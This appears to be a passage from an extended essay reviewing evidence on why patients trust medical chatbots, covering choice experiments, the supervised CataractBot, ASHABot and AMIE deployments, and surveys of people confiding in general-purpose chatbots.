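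But few of the women matched the average. Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% put accuracy first and had no strong views on how the AI was used or who owned it. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. Putting a surgeon's name on a hospital's chatbot might reassure some patients but make no difference to others, who would rather see the chatbot's error rate.

*Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 2,063 Australians. According to Monash University's summary, *AI and breast screening*, women cared most about accuracy. They also wanted clear accountability for errors and did not want the AI's developers to be solely responsible.

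### Trust in the health system

A patient might also trust a chatbot because she trusts the health system that offers it. Nong and Platt surveyed 2,039 US adults in mid-2023 (*Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). About 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them.

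People with high general trust in the health system were much more likely to trust its use of AI. Their odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly were 4.29 times those of people with low general trust, and their odds of trusting it to protect them from harm were 3.97 times as high. These figures compare odds, not probabilities. If 20 in 100 people with low general trust believed the system would use AI responsibly, odds 4.29 times as high would mean about 52 in 100 people with high general trust believed it.

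People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust the system with AI. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. This suggests that people were relying largely on their trust in the institution rather than judging the software on its merits.

Nong and Platt surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether general trust causes trust in the use of AI. They asked only about the health system, and someone who thinks well of it will probably think well of most things it does. Respondents might have trusted their own doctor even more. They tested AI knowledge with a single true-or-false question about whether AI tools can make treatment recommendations to doctors, which is a crude measure of what people understand.

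*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, based on a survey of more than 12,000 patients, reports a different pattern for knowledge of AI. About 80% of self-described AI experts had a positive attitude towards health facilities that use AI for diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who said they knew nothing about it. This is compatible with the American result, because people who like AI may learn more about it, and liking AI is different from trusting a particular hospital to use it well.

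### What the doctor does with the AI

In the studies so far, the human is either present or absent. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, kept the doctor and varied whether and how he used AI. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany read about four eye consultations, including an emergency with a detached retina and a routine check for glaucoma. Each participant read about a doctor who worked without AI, one whose AI highlighted features of the eye images, or one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor made the final decision in every version.

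On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the decisions was 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Ratings of the provider's trustworthiness fell from 5.40 to 4.93. Participants' willingness to follow the advice fell from 5.62 to 5.42, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. This pattern resembles the gap between reported trust and behaviour that Everett and colleagues describe in a study of AI moral advisers.

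A second experiment with 570 people also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. When he looked at it together with the eye images, an AI that suggested a diagnosis again earned lower ratings than one that only highlighted features. When he formed his own opinion before consulting the AI, the one that suggested a diagnosis was no longer rated lower. Many participants wrote that they feared a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

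Every version included a responsible doctor, so his presence cannot explain why trust varied. Participants seem to have cared whether he was thinking for himself. This is a problem for the surgeon who oversees the chatbot. When he reads a transcript, he sees the patient's question and the chatbot's answer together, as in the versions that lowered trust in the doctors. He could read the question first and decide what he would have said, but that takes longer, and patients would have to know that he does it.

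Schaffernak and colleagues made the doctor a stranger so that participants would not think of their own doctors. Their results therefore don't cover patients who already know their surgeon, and the surgeon's name might matter more to those patients.

### What cancer patients want

Interviews give much stronger support to the idea that people's trust in AI depends on their trust in a person. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Norwegian men whose diagnosis had involved an AI tool that reads MRI scans. Most didn't need to understand the tool, because they had met good doctors and nurses over the years and trusted them to choose good equipment. One man said that trust in AI "really comes down to trust in the person".

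The men thought AI was, or would become, more accurate than radiologists, but they still wanted a doctor to make the final decision and be accountable for it. One explained that with a machine "you would not have anybody to blame". They also said they would forgive a doctor's mistake more easily than a machine's, because people make mistakes.

They did not want the doctor to ignore the AI, though. One man imagined a doctor who overruled the AI's warning and declared him healthy, only for cancer to develop within a year. He said his trust in the health system would suffer. He wanted an accountable doctor who also paid attention when the software was right.

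Berger and colleagues acknowledge that several of the men had a limited understanding of what the AI was or how it had contributed to their diagnosis. All of them had agreed to its use, so men who distrusted it from the start were probably missing from the study.

*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from Belgium. Of 51 prostate cancer patients, 71% thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it used in their own diagnosis. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about accountability and about losing human contact. In later interviews, patients wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible, and one said "there has to be a physician behind it".

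The Belgian doctors agreed that they would be responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the software works. This puts them in the "moral crumple zone". If hospitals met the patients' demand for an answerable doctor without giving doctors any authority over the software, they would put more doctors in that position.

Other patients were less attached to a single doctor. In the survey for *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 91% wanted a radiologist to check a computer's diagnosis, yet 52% would accept AI that outperformed radiologists. Asked who should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, 76% named the hospital, 70% the radiologist and 55% the program's developer, so many evidently wanted more than one party to be accountable. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a study of AI that examines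 prostate tissue, 105 of 128 patients thought it important to know who kept ultimate responsibility. No other factor was important to as many patients, but the study does not show whether they wanted a person to have that responsibility.

*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 interview and focus-group studies with a total of 528 patients. Trust and accountability came up in 13 of the studies. Patients worried that they would not know whether to blame the developer, the hospital or the clinician for an error, and many were more willing to accept AI if their own medical team recommended it. The reviewers have high confidence that this theme fairly represents what patients said in these studies, but the review does not measure how many patients feel this way. The review also set out to find concerns, and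 its 528 patients include the 18 Norwegian men, so it is not wholly independent support for Berger and colleagues.

### Why interviews and choice experiments disagree

An interviewee can ask for both an accurate AI and an accountable doctor without saying how many missed cancers he would accept in exchange for the doctor. Bracic and colleagues, by contrast, made people choose between a visit with a clinician and one with a better AI. Interviewers also bring up accountability themselves. Koshmanova and colleagues asked each patient who should be responsible if AI led to an error, and it would be strange for a patient to answer that nobody should be.

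Choice experiments have the opposite weakness, because they cannot detect a preference for a feature that researchers left out. Respondents may also assume things that the descriptions don't mention. The clinic in the story about the rash had staff and presumably a legal duty to its patients, so Americans may have assumed that someone would answer for a mistake even at the visits without a clinician. If so, the experiment measured how much people valued having a clinician in addition to the accountability they already assumed.

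The participants also differed. The men in Norway and Belgium had cancer and doctors they knew, and the Norwegians said they would let AI handle something less serious, such as a broken bone, without supervision. The Americans were imagining a rash. The two groups probably didn't care equally about who was in charge.

Another difference is whether people treat accountability as a requirement or as one benefit among several. Suppose half of all patients refuse any AI without an answerable doctor, however accurate it is, and the other half care only about accuracy. A choice experiment that reports only averages would make it look as if all patients care moderately about both. A few interviews could easily include mostly patients of one kind. The split among the Australian women suggests that something like this happens, although opposing AI is not the same as demanding an accountable doctor.

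Neither surveys nor experiments are a good substitute for watching what people do. Zhang and colleagues found that all 27 studies in their review used hypothetical choices, and none compared them with real ones. Records from chatbots already in use are better evidence of behaviour, but chatbot operators rarely vary one thing at a time.

### Experiments on who answers and who pays

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) varies the legal rules about who must pay for a harm involving generative AI, but it does not test whether people would trust the AI more under one rule than another. Participants act as mock jurors and divide the fault between the company that deployed the AI, the user and the victim. Different groups learn different rules, and as participants enter their percentages, a dashboard shows them how much the victim could collect from each defendant. The aim is to find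 out whether jurors shift the blame to get the payout they prefer.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian experiment on AI in facial surgery, summarises other surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible when AI-assisted care causes harm, while physicians point to developers and institutions. These findings help predict who will receive complaints, but a patient can blame a doctor after the harm even if the doctor's name played no part in her decision to trust the AI.

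Nobody appears to have tested the central claim directly. Bracic and colleagues varied whether a clinician was present, and Ploug and colleagues and Toh and colleagues varied who was responsible, but none of them separated the effects of presence and responsibility. A direct test would need one doctor who is in the room but not responsible for the AI, and another who is responsible for it but never meets the patient, just as the surgeon would never meet most readers. It would also need a version in which the hospital takes responsibility without naming anyone, and the AI would have to give some right and some wrong advice.

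## What did users trust in chatbots that had people behind them?

Hospitals, companies and charities have run chatbots with people behind them for users who were awaiting surgery, caring for newborns or looking for help after abuse. These users faced real consequences, unlike survey participants asked to imagine having a rash. But the operators seldom varied who was behind the chatbot, so their records provide only suggestive evidence of what users trusted.

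The chatbot most similar to the gallbladder patient's is CataractBot, a WhatsApp assistant that Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore and Microsoft Research built for people having cataract surgery. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that ran from November 2023 to January 2024. The bot used GPT-4, a model several generations behind today's, so its error rates are out of date. Its design, in which a qualified person checks the software's answers, is still used elsewhere and is usually called "expert in the loop".

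### From question mark to green tick

A patient or carer typed or spoke a question in one of five languages. GPT-4 wrote an answer from documents that hospital staff had chosen, which arrived about 12 seconds later. A question mark icon showed that nobody had checked the answer. If the documents didn't cover the question, the reply was "I don't know".

If the question was medical, the surgeon due to operate on that patient then received it with the answer and the documents the answer was based on. He could tap yes or no to "Is the answer accurate and complete?", or pass the question to a patient coordinator, who handled scheduling and insurance. If he tapped yes, the question mark changed to a green tick and the patient got a notification. If he tapped no, it changed to a red cross and the patient got a message to wait. The surgeon then typed a correction, which could be rough, and GPT-4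 combined it with the original answer. The patient received the combined version with a green tick.

If the surgeon hadn't responded within three hours, the question also went to a senior "escalation" doctor, and either could handle it. After six hours, both got reminders. The senior doctor also decided each day which corrections to add to the hospital's documents, so that the next patient to ask would get a better answer straight away.

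Ramjee and colleagues considered holding back every answer until a doctor had approved it. Hospital staff thought that patients who had to wait would ring the hospital or search the web, so the chatbot sent its answers at once and doctors checked them afterwards. The check took 163 minutes on average, and the doctors and coordinators were most active at lunch and at the end of the working day. A woman who asked about a leaking wound at two in the morning would have gone back to bed relying on an unchecked answer, marked with a question mark. One carer said that if eye drops are due every two hours, a check that takes longer than that is useless.

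To save time, the surgeons never saw the combined version of an answer they had corrected, so the green tick signalled approval of words the surgeon hadn't read.

### The hospital, the surgeon and the tick

Nineteen patients and 30 carers used the chatbot in the pilot, and Ramjee and colleagues interviewed many of them. Six said they trusted the chatbot because they trusted the hospital. They had chosen it for the operation, and a coordinator there had told them to sign up. The WhatsApp account also displayed the hospital's name and a green tick, which WhatsApp used to confirm that the account was genuine. A separate green tick on the screen did relate to a doctor, and someone who confused the two could have thought that every answer had been medically checked.

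Others withheld trust until a doctor's tick appeared. One carer said that trust "only came when I saw the green tick mark", explaining that "somebody is checking it, confirming it". The carer referred to "somebody" rather than a particular surgeon, so this seems to be trust in the checking itself, and any competent checker would probably have been enough.

A few users did want to talk to the surgeon himself. One carer had signed up "so I can talk directly to the doctor", and four people used the chatbot to send the staff messages, including a request for a phone call.

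Patients with these different kinds of trust would react differently if the hospital changed who checked the answers. A patient who trusts the hospital should accept any doctor it assigns, and one who trusts checking should accept a competent doctor from another hospital. But a patient who trusts her own surgeon has no reason to trust a stranger's tick. In the pilot, the operating surgeons checked 76% of the medical answers and the senior doctor checked the other 24%, often for people he or she had never met. The tick was the same in both cases, so a patient who assumed that her surgeon had approved every answer was wrong about a quarter of the time. An experiment could have marked the two kinds of tick differently to see whether patients cared.

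Ramjee and colleagues conclude that users' trust came from knowing that their own doctor was checking. Their interviews support only the weaker claim that it came from knowing a human was checking. Patients and carers from 22 of the 31 families spoke to a researcher at the hospital on the day of surgery, which is an awkward time to express doubts about the hospital.

Four users also said that once a doctor had corrected an answer, they trusted the unchecked answers less, which the hospital probably didn't want. One asked, "should I even trust the bot?" Another had read that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous, but the doctor then said it was fine. Some of this distrust seems warranted, since the unchecked answers were less reliable. But the red cross didn't distinguish false answers from incomplete ones, and about 77% of the experts' corrections added missing information, while only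 11% corrected a fact. Users who took the cross to mean that the software had made a factual error would often have been mistaken.

### Six months of checking

The hospital then ran CataractBot for 24 weeks. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, report that staff signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent a total of 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers, taking 160 minutes on average.

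| | Medical questions | Logistical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number asked | 1,268 | 529 |
| Software replied "I don't know" | 9% | 23% |
| Expert judged the answer accurate and complete (of those checked) | 85% | 69% |
| Went to a second expert after three hours | 52% | 69% |
| Nobody ever checked | 1% | 25% |

The neglected questions were mostly about practical matters such as when to arrive, and about 78% of them came on the day before surgery, when patients most wanted to know. Sachdeva and colleagues think the staff had little incentive to answer them. An answer about one patient's schedule helped only that patient, while a correction about post-operative diet went into the hospital's documents and saved work later. In about 18 cases an expert marked an answer as wrong and the patient got a message to wait for a correction, but nobody sent one.

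Anyone who trusted the service because someone was checking was let down here, though mostly on matters a phone call could settle. The doctors checked nearly all of the medical questions, but for just over half of those, the patient's own surgeon hadn't responded within three hours.

The surgeons also disagreed with each other. The chatbot told one person that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and a surgeon approved the answer. Another surgeon corrected it to two weeks, and the senior doctor added the correction to the documents without removing the earlier advice. After that, patients were told "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and individual surgeons kept correcting the answers to match their own preferences. When a carer asked about using a sewing machine, the operating surgeon said to wait a month, and the senior doctor changed this to about three weeks for future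 patients. A tick meant that one surgeon agreed with the answer, so a patient would be mistaken to take it as the hospital's considered view.

The answers were more accurate before checking than the number of crosses implied. The doctors corrected about 15% of the medical answers, but fewer than one in ten of those corrections changed a fact. That comes to about 15 answers out of 1,268, and several of those corrections reflected a surgeon's preference rather than an error. If the doctors caught every mistake, a patient who followed the medical answers without waiting for the checks would have met a factual mistake about once in 85 questions. The checks were still useful, and as the corrections accumulated, the share of answers that experts approved rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four.

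Sachdeva and colleagues worked from message logs, so they could report what users asked and how long they waited, but not what they trusted. They note that interviewers can influence what participants say, which is a reason to be careful with the pilot's quotations.

### "Not completely wrong"

The doctors probably did not catch all the mistakes. In June and July 2025, nine eye surgeons at the hospital's Jaipur and Hyderabad branches answered 144 questions from patients. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited drafts by a newer model, GPT-4o, and revised other drafts by telling the software what to change. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the surgeons could edit a draft directly, they left 76% of the drafts unchanged.

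Some of those drafts contained advice the surgeons wouldn't have given. One surgeon tells his patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". If he had done this in CataractBot, his patient would have seen a green tick beside advice that contradicted what he tells patients in person. Another surgeon worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". The surgeons did catch clear errors, such as a draft that said cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye.

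However, the patients would probably have been better off with the checked drafts than with what the surgeons wrote themselves. Other surgeons, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated 14 of the 144 handwritten ones as harmful, compared with 7 of the edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. The handwritten answers were short, averaging about 90 characters, and the surgeons admitted they worried about forgetting things.

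This weakens the case for trusting a message more because the surgeon wrote it. A patient might prefer her surgeon's own words, but this evidence suggests they would be worse than a GPT-4o draft he had only glanced at. However, Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of drafts that surgeons hadn't reviewed, so they can't say how much of the quality came from the surgeons and how much from GPT-4o. The study also included no patients.

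### Writing for the record

Putting the surgeons' advice in writing changed how they wrote. Ramjee and colleagues report that the permanent record made the doctors and coordinators in the CataractBot pilot "somewhat nervous". The senior doctor said that they had to be "very lawyer-like in our conversation", in case something they had written came back to bite them. (This doctor was also one of the study's authors, so it is at least not the complaint of an outsider with a grudge against the project.)

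Whether lawyerly answers are good for patients depends on what the nervous doctor does. He might look up a dose before approving it, or he might protect himself at the patient's expense by telling everyone to come in. One exchange in the pilot looks a little like the second case. A carer asked whether the patient could safely postpone her surgery until February, and the doctor replied, "Please come and check". The carer was annoyed, because the hospital had already examined the patient and another visit would take two or three hours. But the doctor may just have lacked the patient's notes, since the software had no access to hospital records.

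The surgeons in the 2025 study, by contrast, almost always deleted closing lines such as "consult your doctor". One complained that the software was "overly cautious and ambivalent" when patients wanted a definite answer, such as no swimming for a month. But these surgeons were answering for researchers, and no patient could later hold them to what they had said. It would be useful to know whether they would still delete such lines if their names appeared on the answers.

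### Supervisors who answered as a group

A hospital could try to spare doctors this anxiety by having several people answer together. A chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan did roughly that between May and August 2024. Its users were ASHAs, village health workers with three or four weeks of initial training who look after pregnant women and newborns. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked with 20 ASHAs and 15 supervisors, who were nurse-midwives with 18 months of training.

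The software answered from government handbooks and other documents that doctors had approved. The supervisors didn't check those answers, but the researchers and staff of Khushi Baby, their non-governmental partner in running the project, monitored the conversations throughout. When the documents held no answer, the software sent the question to several supervisors at once. If at least three replied and most of them agreed, it combined their replies and sent the ASHA a single anonymous answer.

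The software couldn't answer 264 clinical questions, and the supervisors reached a consensus on only 19 of them. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found out some other way. The supervisors ignored most of the prompts because they had no incentive to respond, were already overworked, and thought some of the questions were too basic.

The supervisors were also afraid of being held accountable by their colleagues and superiors, although the ASHAs would never see who had answered. One supervisor said, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer." She didn't answer a question about how much walking is safe in pregnancy, because the answer depends on the case and she might get it wrong. A minority felt that pooling the answers made each of them less liable.

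Referring questions to a group also meant that when one went unanswered, nobody in particular had failed to answer it. CataractBot's doctors, who received questions about their own patients, left about 1% of the medical questions unchecked, while about 93% of the questions that ASHABot referred to its group of supervisors never got an agreed answer. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because ASHABot's supervisors had to compose answers and three of them had to respond. CataractBot's coordinators were also responsible for particular questions, and they still ignored a quarter of them.

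The ASHAs trusted the chatbot anyway. They had tested it with questions they already knew the answers to, and they liked that it sometimes replied "I don't know". They had also read in its welcome messages that the state health ministry was a partner. "Whatever the government says is correct," one said. When the chatbot and a supervisor disagreed, the ASHAs were more inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because they had seen supervisors make mistakes. Although they could turn to a known, accountable person, they often put more trust in the ministry's backing.

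It is unclear how much of this trust the badge deserved. Before the launch, two doctors rated samples of the chatbot's answers 94% and 85% accurate. During testing, three wrong answers came from inconsistencies in the government's documents, such as conflicting doses. Ramjee and colleagues interviewed only ASHAs who had asked at least ten questions, so the interviews left out anyone who lost faith early.

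Trusting a familiar person could also lead an ASHA to the wrong answer. The most active user believed that patients should take iron tablets at night after food, but the chatbot correctly recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who shared her mistake, and they stuck with the wrong advice.

Some ASHAs misunderstood who was reading their messages. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced her to the chatbot was replying. Others valued the chatbot because they could ask it things they wouldn't ask a supervisor. Many people who confide in chatbots prefer that no human is involved.

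### When users are wrong about who is there

The opposite mistake led a charity to shut down an earlier chatbot. Chayn, which supports survivors of gender-based violence, launched Little Window in 2017 to answer questions and direct people to pages on its website. Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen (2026) report in *Resisting Humanization* that Chayn took it offline in April 2020, after staff read the chat logs and realised that many distressed users thought they were talking to a person, despite notices saying that they weren't.

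These users may have been trusting a person who didn't exist. Such trust can't be warranted, however good the answers are, because no trustworthy person is causing it. CataractBot's users made a similar but milder mistake. In the pilot, 18 of them addressed the software as "Doctor", "Sir" or "Ma'am", but they were partly right, since a doctor or coordinator was likely to read their messages within a few hours. A survivor who told Little Window that she was in danger might have expected a person to act that night.

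Chayn's 2025 successor, Survivor AI, helps people ask online platforms to take down intimate images published without their consent. It uses a language model but isn't conversational, and its interface shows which steps involve the model. Rossi and colleagues approve of this restraint and describe the design choices behind it, but they present no measurements of whether users understand the tool better than its predecessor. Users probably do, because they are unlikely to mistake a form that produces a letter for a sympathetic listener.

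On Koko, a service where people ask for emotional support and other users reply, the helpers were real people but didn't always write their own replies. In October 2022 Koko let them generate replies with GPT-3, an early language model, which they could then edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received support this way. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones, but that the arrangement "didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped write the messages. According to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, he also wrote that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

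In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that the "people" who had learned that a machine helped write the messages were himself and his team, not Koko's users. He said the users had known all along, because Koko had explained it when they joined and each message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If that is right, users preferred messages that they knew a machine had helped to write, and it was the company's own staff who found them sterile. Popular Science, however, reported that users did not appear to have had any warning up front. Both accounts rest largely on what Morris said, and neither gives data that anyone else could check, so Koko is weak evidence about users' reactions in either direction.

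The discomfort is still understandable. A cataract patient wants her surgeon's judgement, and he can give it by approving a paragraph he didn't write. A person who writes to a stranger on Koko at a bad moment may mainly want someone to take trouble over the reply. A helper who sends a generated paragraph after a two-second glance has taken very little trouble, even though a human approved the message. If trust depends on goodwill, as Baier thinks, a human's approval counts for less when the user came for goodwill.

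### Patients under a doctor's supervision

The best experiment on a supervised medical chatbot is from late 2024. Alan, a French health insurer, already ran a chat service where members put questions to doctors. For three weeks it offered an AI assistant called Mo in a random half of suitable conversations. A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, could hide a message and take over, and had to speak to the patient at the end. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings across 926 cases. Patients found conversations with Mo slightly clearer and more satisfying than those with doctors alone, and trusted the information about equally in both.

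Both groups had a doctor responsible for the conversation, so the experiment suggests that adding AI need not reduce trust when the doctor stays. It can't show what would have happened without a doctor. Patients also reached the survey from the screen on which the doctor signed off the conversation, so they had probably just heard from a human when they rated their trust. Most of the authors worked for Alan.

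A more recent study involved a doctor even more closely. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE, a conversational system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses, at a primary care clinic between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). In the study, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and could stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk, but no doctor had to. Afterwards the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes, and a different clinician saw the patient at the appointment.

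Patients filled in the General Attitudes towards AI Scale before the chat, after it, and again after their appointment with the clinician. On average, they saw AI as more useful and less worrying after the chat. The change was statistically significant and was still present after the appointment.

This is modest evidence about trust. The scale measures attitudes toward AI in general, and a patient can come to think better of AI without trusting this system with her own chest pain. Patients filled it in after a doctor had discussed the conversation with them, so the doctor may have contributed to the improvement. The study had no comparison group, such as patients who used AMIE with no doctor watching. The patients were paid volunteers, younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

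Brodeur and colleagues also had patients rate the conversation, using a questionnaire that British regulators designed for rating doctors. Most ratings were favourable, and fewer than 10% were unfavourable on any question. AMIE's weakest results were on whether it was honest and trustworthy and whether it would keep information confidential, where more patients chose a neutral answer. When asked whether they were confident in the care AMIE provided, over 20% said they couldn't rate this or that it didn't apply. They may reasonably have felt that software that can't treat them hasn't provided any care. In interviews with 20 of the patients, some praised AMIE as empathetic, worried about the privacy of their data, and wanted it kept away from emergencies.

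Halfway through the study, the team replaced AMIE's underlying model because it responded too slowly. They expected the faster replacement to be only slightly worse. The change was a small, accidental version of the test for warranted trust, but it could hardly have shown much with about 50 patients on each side and little difference in quality to detect. A doctor also watched throughout, which would be the hardest part of the arrangement to keep up with many more patients.

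Doctors are often less directly involved in newer systems. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* (2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant for people with diabetes, including diabetes in pregnancy. Patients report their symptoms daily, the software flags warning signs, and clinicians review these while writing up a visit. The paper lists the effect of these conversations on patients' trust in their clinicians as a question for future research.

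## Why do people confide in chatbots with nobody responsible behind them?

Millions of people now discuss their symptoms, debts and worst moods with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, although no doctor or lawyer has taken responsibility for the answers. This is the best evidence against the psychological claim that people's trust depends on someone being answerable. If it did, people should be reluctant to confide in these chatbots. The evidence is weaker if people use chatbots without trusting them, perhaps because they rely on them only as they would on a bus timetable, or because they have nobody else to ask.

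### How many people do this

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. About 29% had asked about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. In a second KFF poll in May (KFF, 2026), 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

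Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 people in Britain, 37% of whom had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two-thirds of those users had used general-purpose chatbots, and 29% had used dedicated mental health apps.

Other surveys give very different figures. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students surveyed in England used chatbots for this purpose, nearly all of them while also getting help elsewhere. In a survey by BACP, a British counselling association, 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health (*Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*). The two groups differed in age, and the questions probably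 differed too. For example, someone who once asked ChatGPT how to sleep before an exam might count as a user in one survey but not in the other.

The people with the most at stake don't seem to hold back from confiding in chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half do.

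### Trust, reliance or no alternative

When KFF asked users why they had turned to AI, about 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and 36% said the same of feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a health care provider's. If the woman with the leaking dressing had asked ChatGPT at two in the morning because it would reply in seconds, she could have done so without thinking it owed her anything. By the definitions used here, she would then have been relying on it without trusting it.

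KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. The figures for mental health were 62% and 16%. These questions mostly measure reliance, since they ask whether the information is reliable. It is also unclear whether people use AI because they trust it or come to trust it by using it.

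Nearly four in ten people who had used AI for mental health advice did not say they trusted it even a fair amount. Many users may have treated the answer as something to check. About 58% of those who asked about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, so an accountable person was eventually involved. Only 42% of those who asked about their mental health followed up with a professional.

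Some people used chatbots partly because seeing a doctor was expensive or difficult to arrange. About 19% of the users KFF surveyed gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% (38% of those under 30) gave having no regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to.

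Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports a British survey in which 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health had done so instead of getting formal support. Of that 60%, 31% preferred AI (about 19% of all users) and 18% could not get formal support (about 11% of all users). The first group counts against the view that people want an answerable human above all. But 84% of respondents said it was important to have access to a human as well, so most people do not seem to want the chatbot on its own.

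Trust in the companies, or in the government that is supposed to regulate them, is unlikely to be a general explanation for why people confide in chatbots. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center, which found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, 59% distrust the companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67% distrust the government to regulate it. Even if every non-user distrusts the government on this, at least 16% of adults must both use chatbots and distrust it, and at least 8% must both use them and distrust the companies. The true overlaps are probably much larger.

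People's behavior also differs from their beliefs about privacy. KFF found that 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results, and about 65% of those who had done so were concerned about its privacy. They were taking a chance more than trusting the service, because they didn't have much confidence that anyone would protect them.

Some of this may be trust rather than mere reliance. KFF does not report whether users thought anybody was responsible for the answers, and some of them may have assumed that somebody was. People also feel let down by chatbots, as we would expect if they had trusted them. But usage could be high even if people trusted chatbots very little.

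### Talking when nobody is listening

People can also be drawn to chatbots partly because no person is involved. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey in which 18% of American adults said they used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. In the Mental Health UK poll, 24% of users mentioned being uncomfortable discussing their mental health with friends or family.

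People keep things from their doctors too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Patients often left out their worries about what the diagnosis might be.

Lucas and co-authors tested in 2014 whether people open up more to a machine. Participants had a clinical screening interview with a "virtual human", an animated character on a screen, which some believed was fully automated and others believed a person was controlling. According to Peart and colleagues, those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, worried less about the impression they were making, and displayed sadness more intensely. Since the groups differed in what they believed about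 the interviewer, the experiment suggests that people may be franker simply because they think nobody is there.

By contrast, participants in an *MIS Quarterly* experiment found identical messages more judgmental when a label attributed them to a chatbot. Both results can be true, because one concerns what people are willing to say and the other how they take the reply. Someone may find it easier to tell a machine than a nurse that she has been drinking, yet feel more insulted when the machine asks whether she has considered cutting down.

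Neither experiment shows that people trust chatbots more than they trust other people. A man can write about his marriage in a diary without trusting the diary, as long as he believes nobody will read it. Confiding in a person exposes him to judgement and gossip, so he may need to trust that person first. If he believes that a chatbot cannot judge him or gossip, he needs less trust to tell it the same thing. Candour towards chatbots is therefore weaker evidence against the psychological claim than it looks, because it may show that people will talk when little trust is needed.

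But unlike the diary, the chatbot replies, so the man also risks following bad advice about his marriage. Keeping his question private does not protect him from that.

This creates a problem for the surgeon who reads his chatbot's transcripts every morning. Reading them makes him a real steward, but it also means that a person sees what patients disclose. A patient who has been smoking since her operation might tell ChatGPT but not the hospital's chatbot, and would then get advice based on the facts from the service that nobody supervises. If Lucas and co-authors are right, naming the person who oversees a service could make it less useful to some patients, even though the oversight is real.

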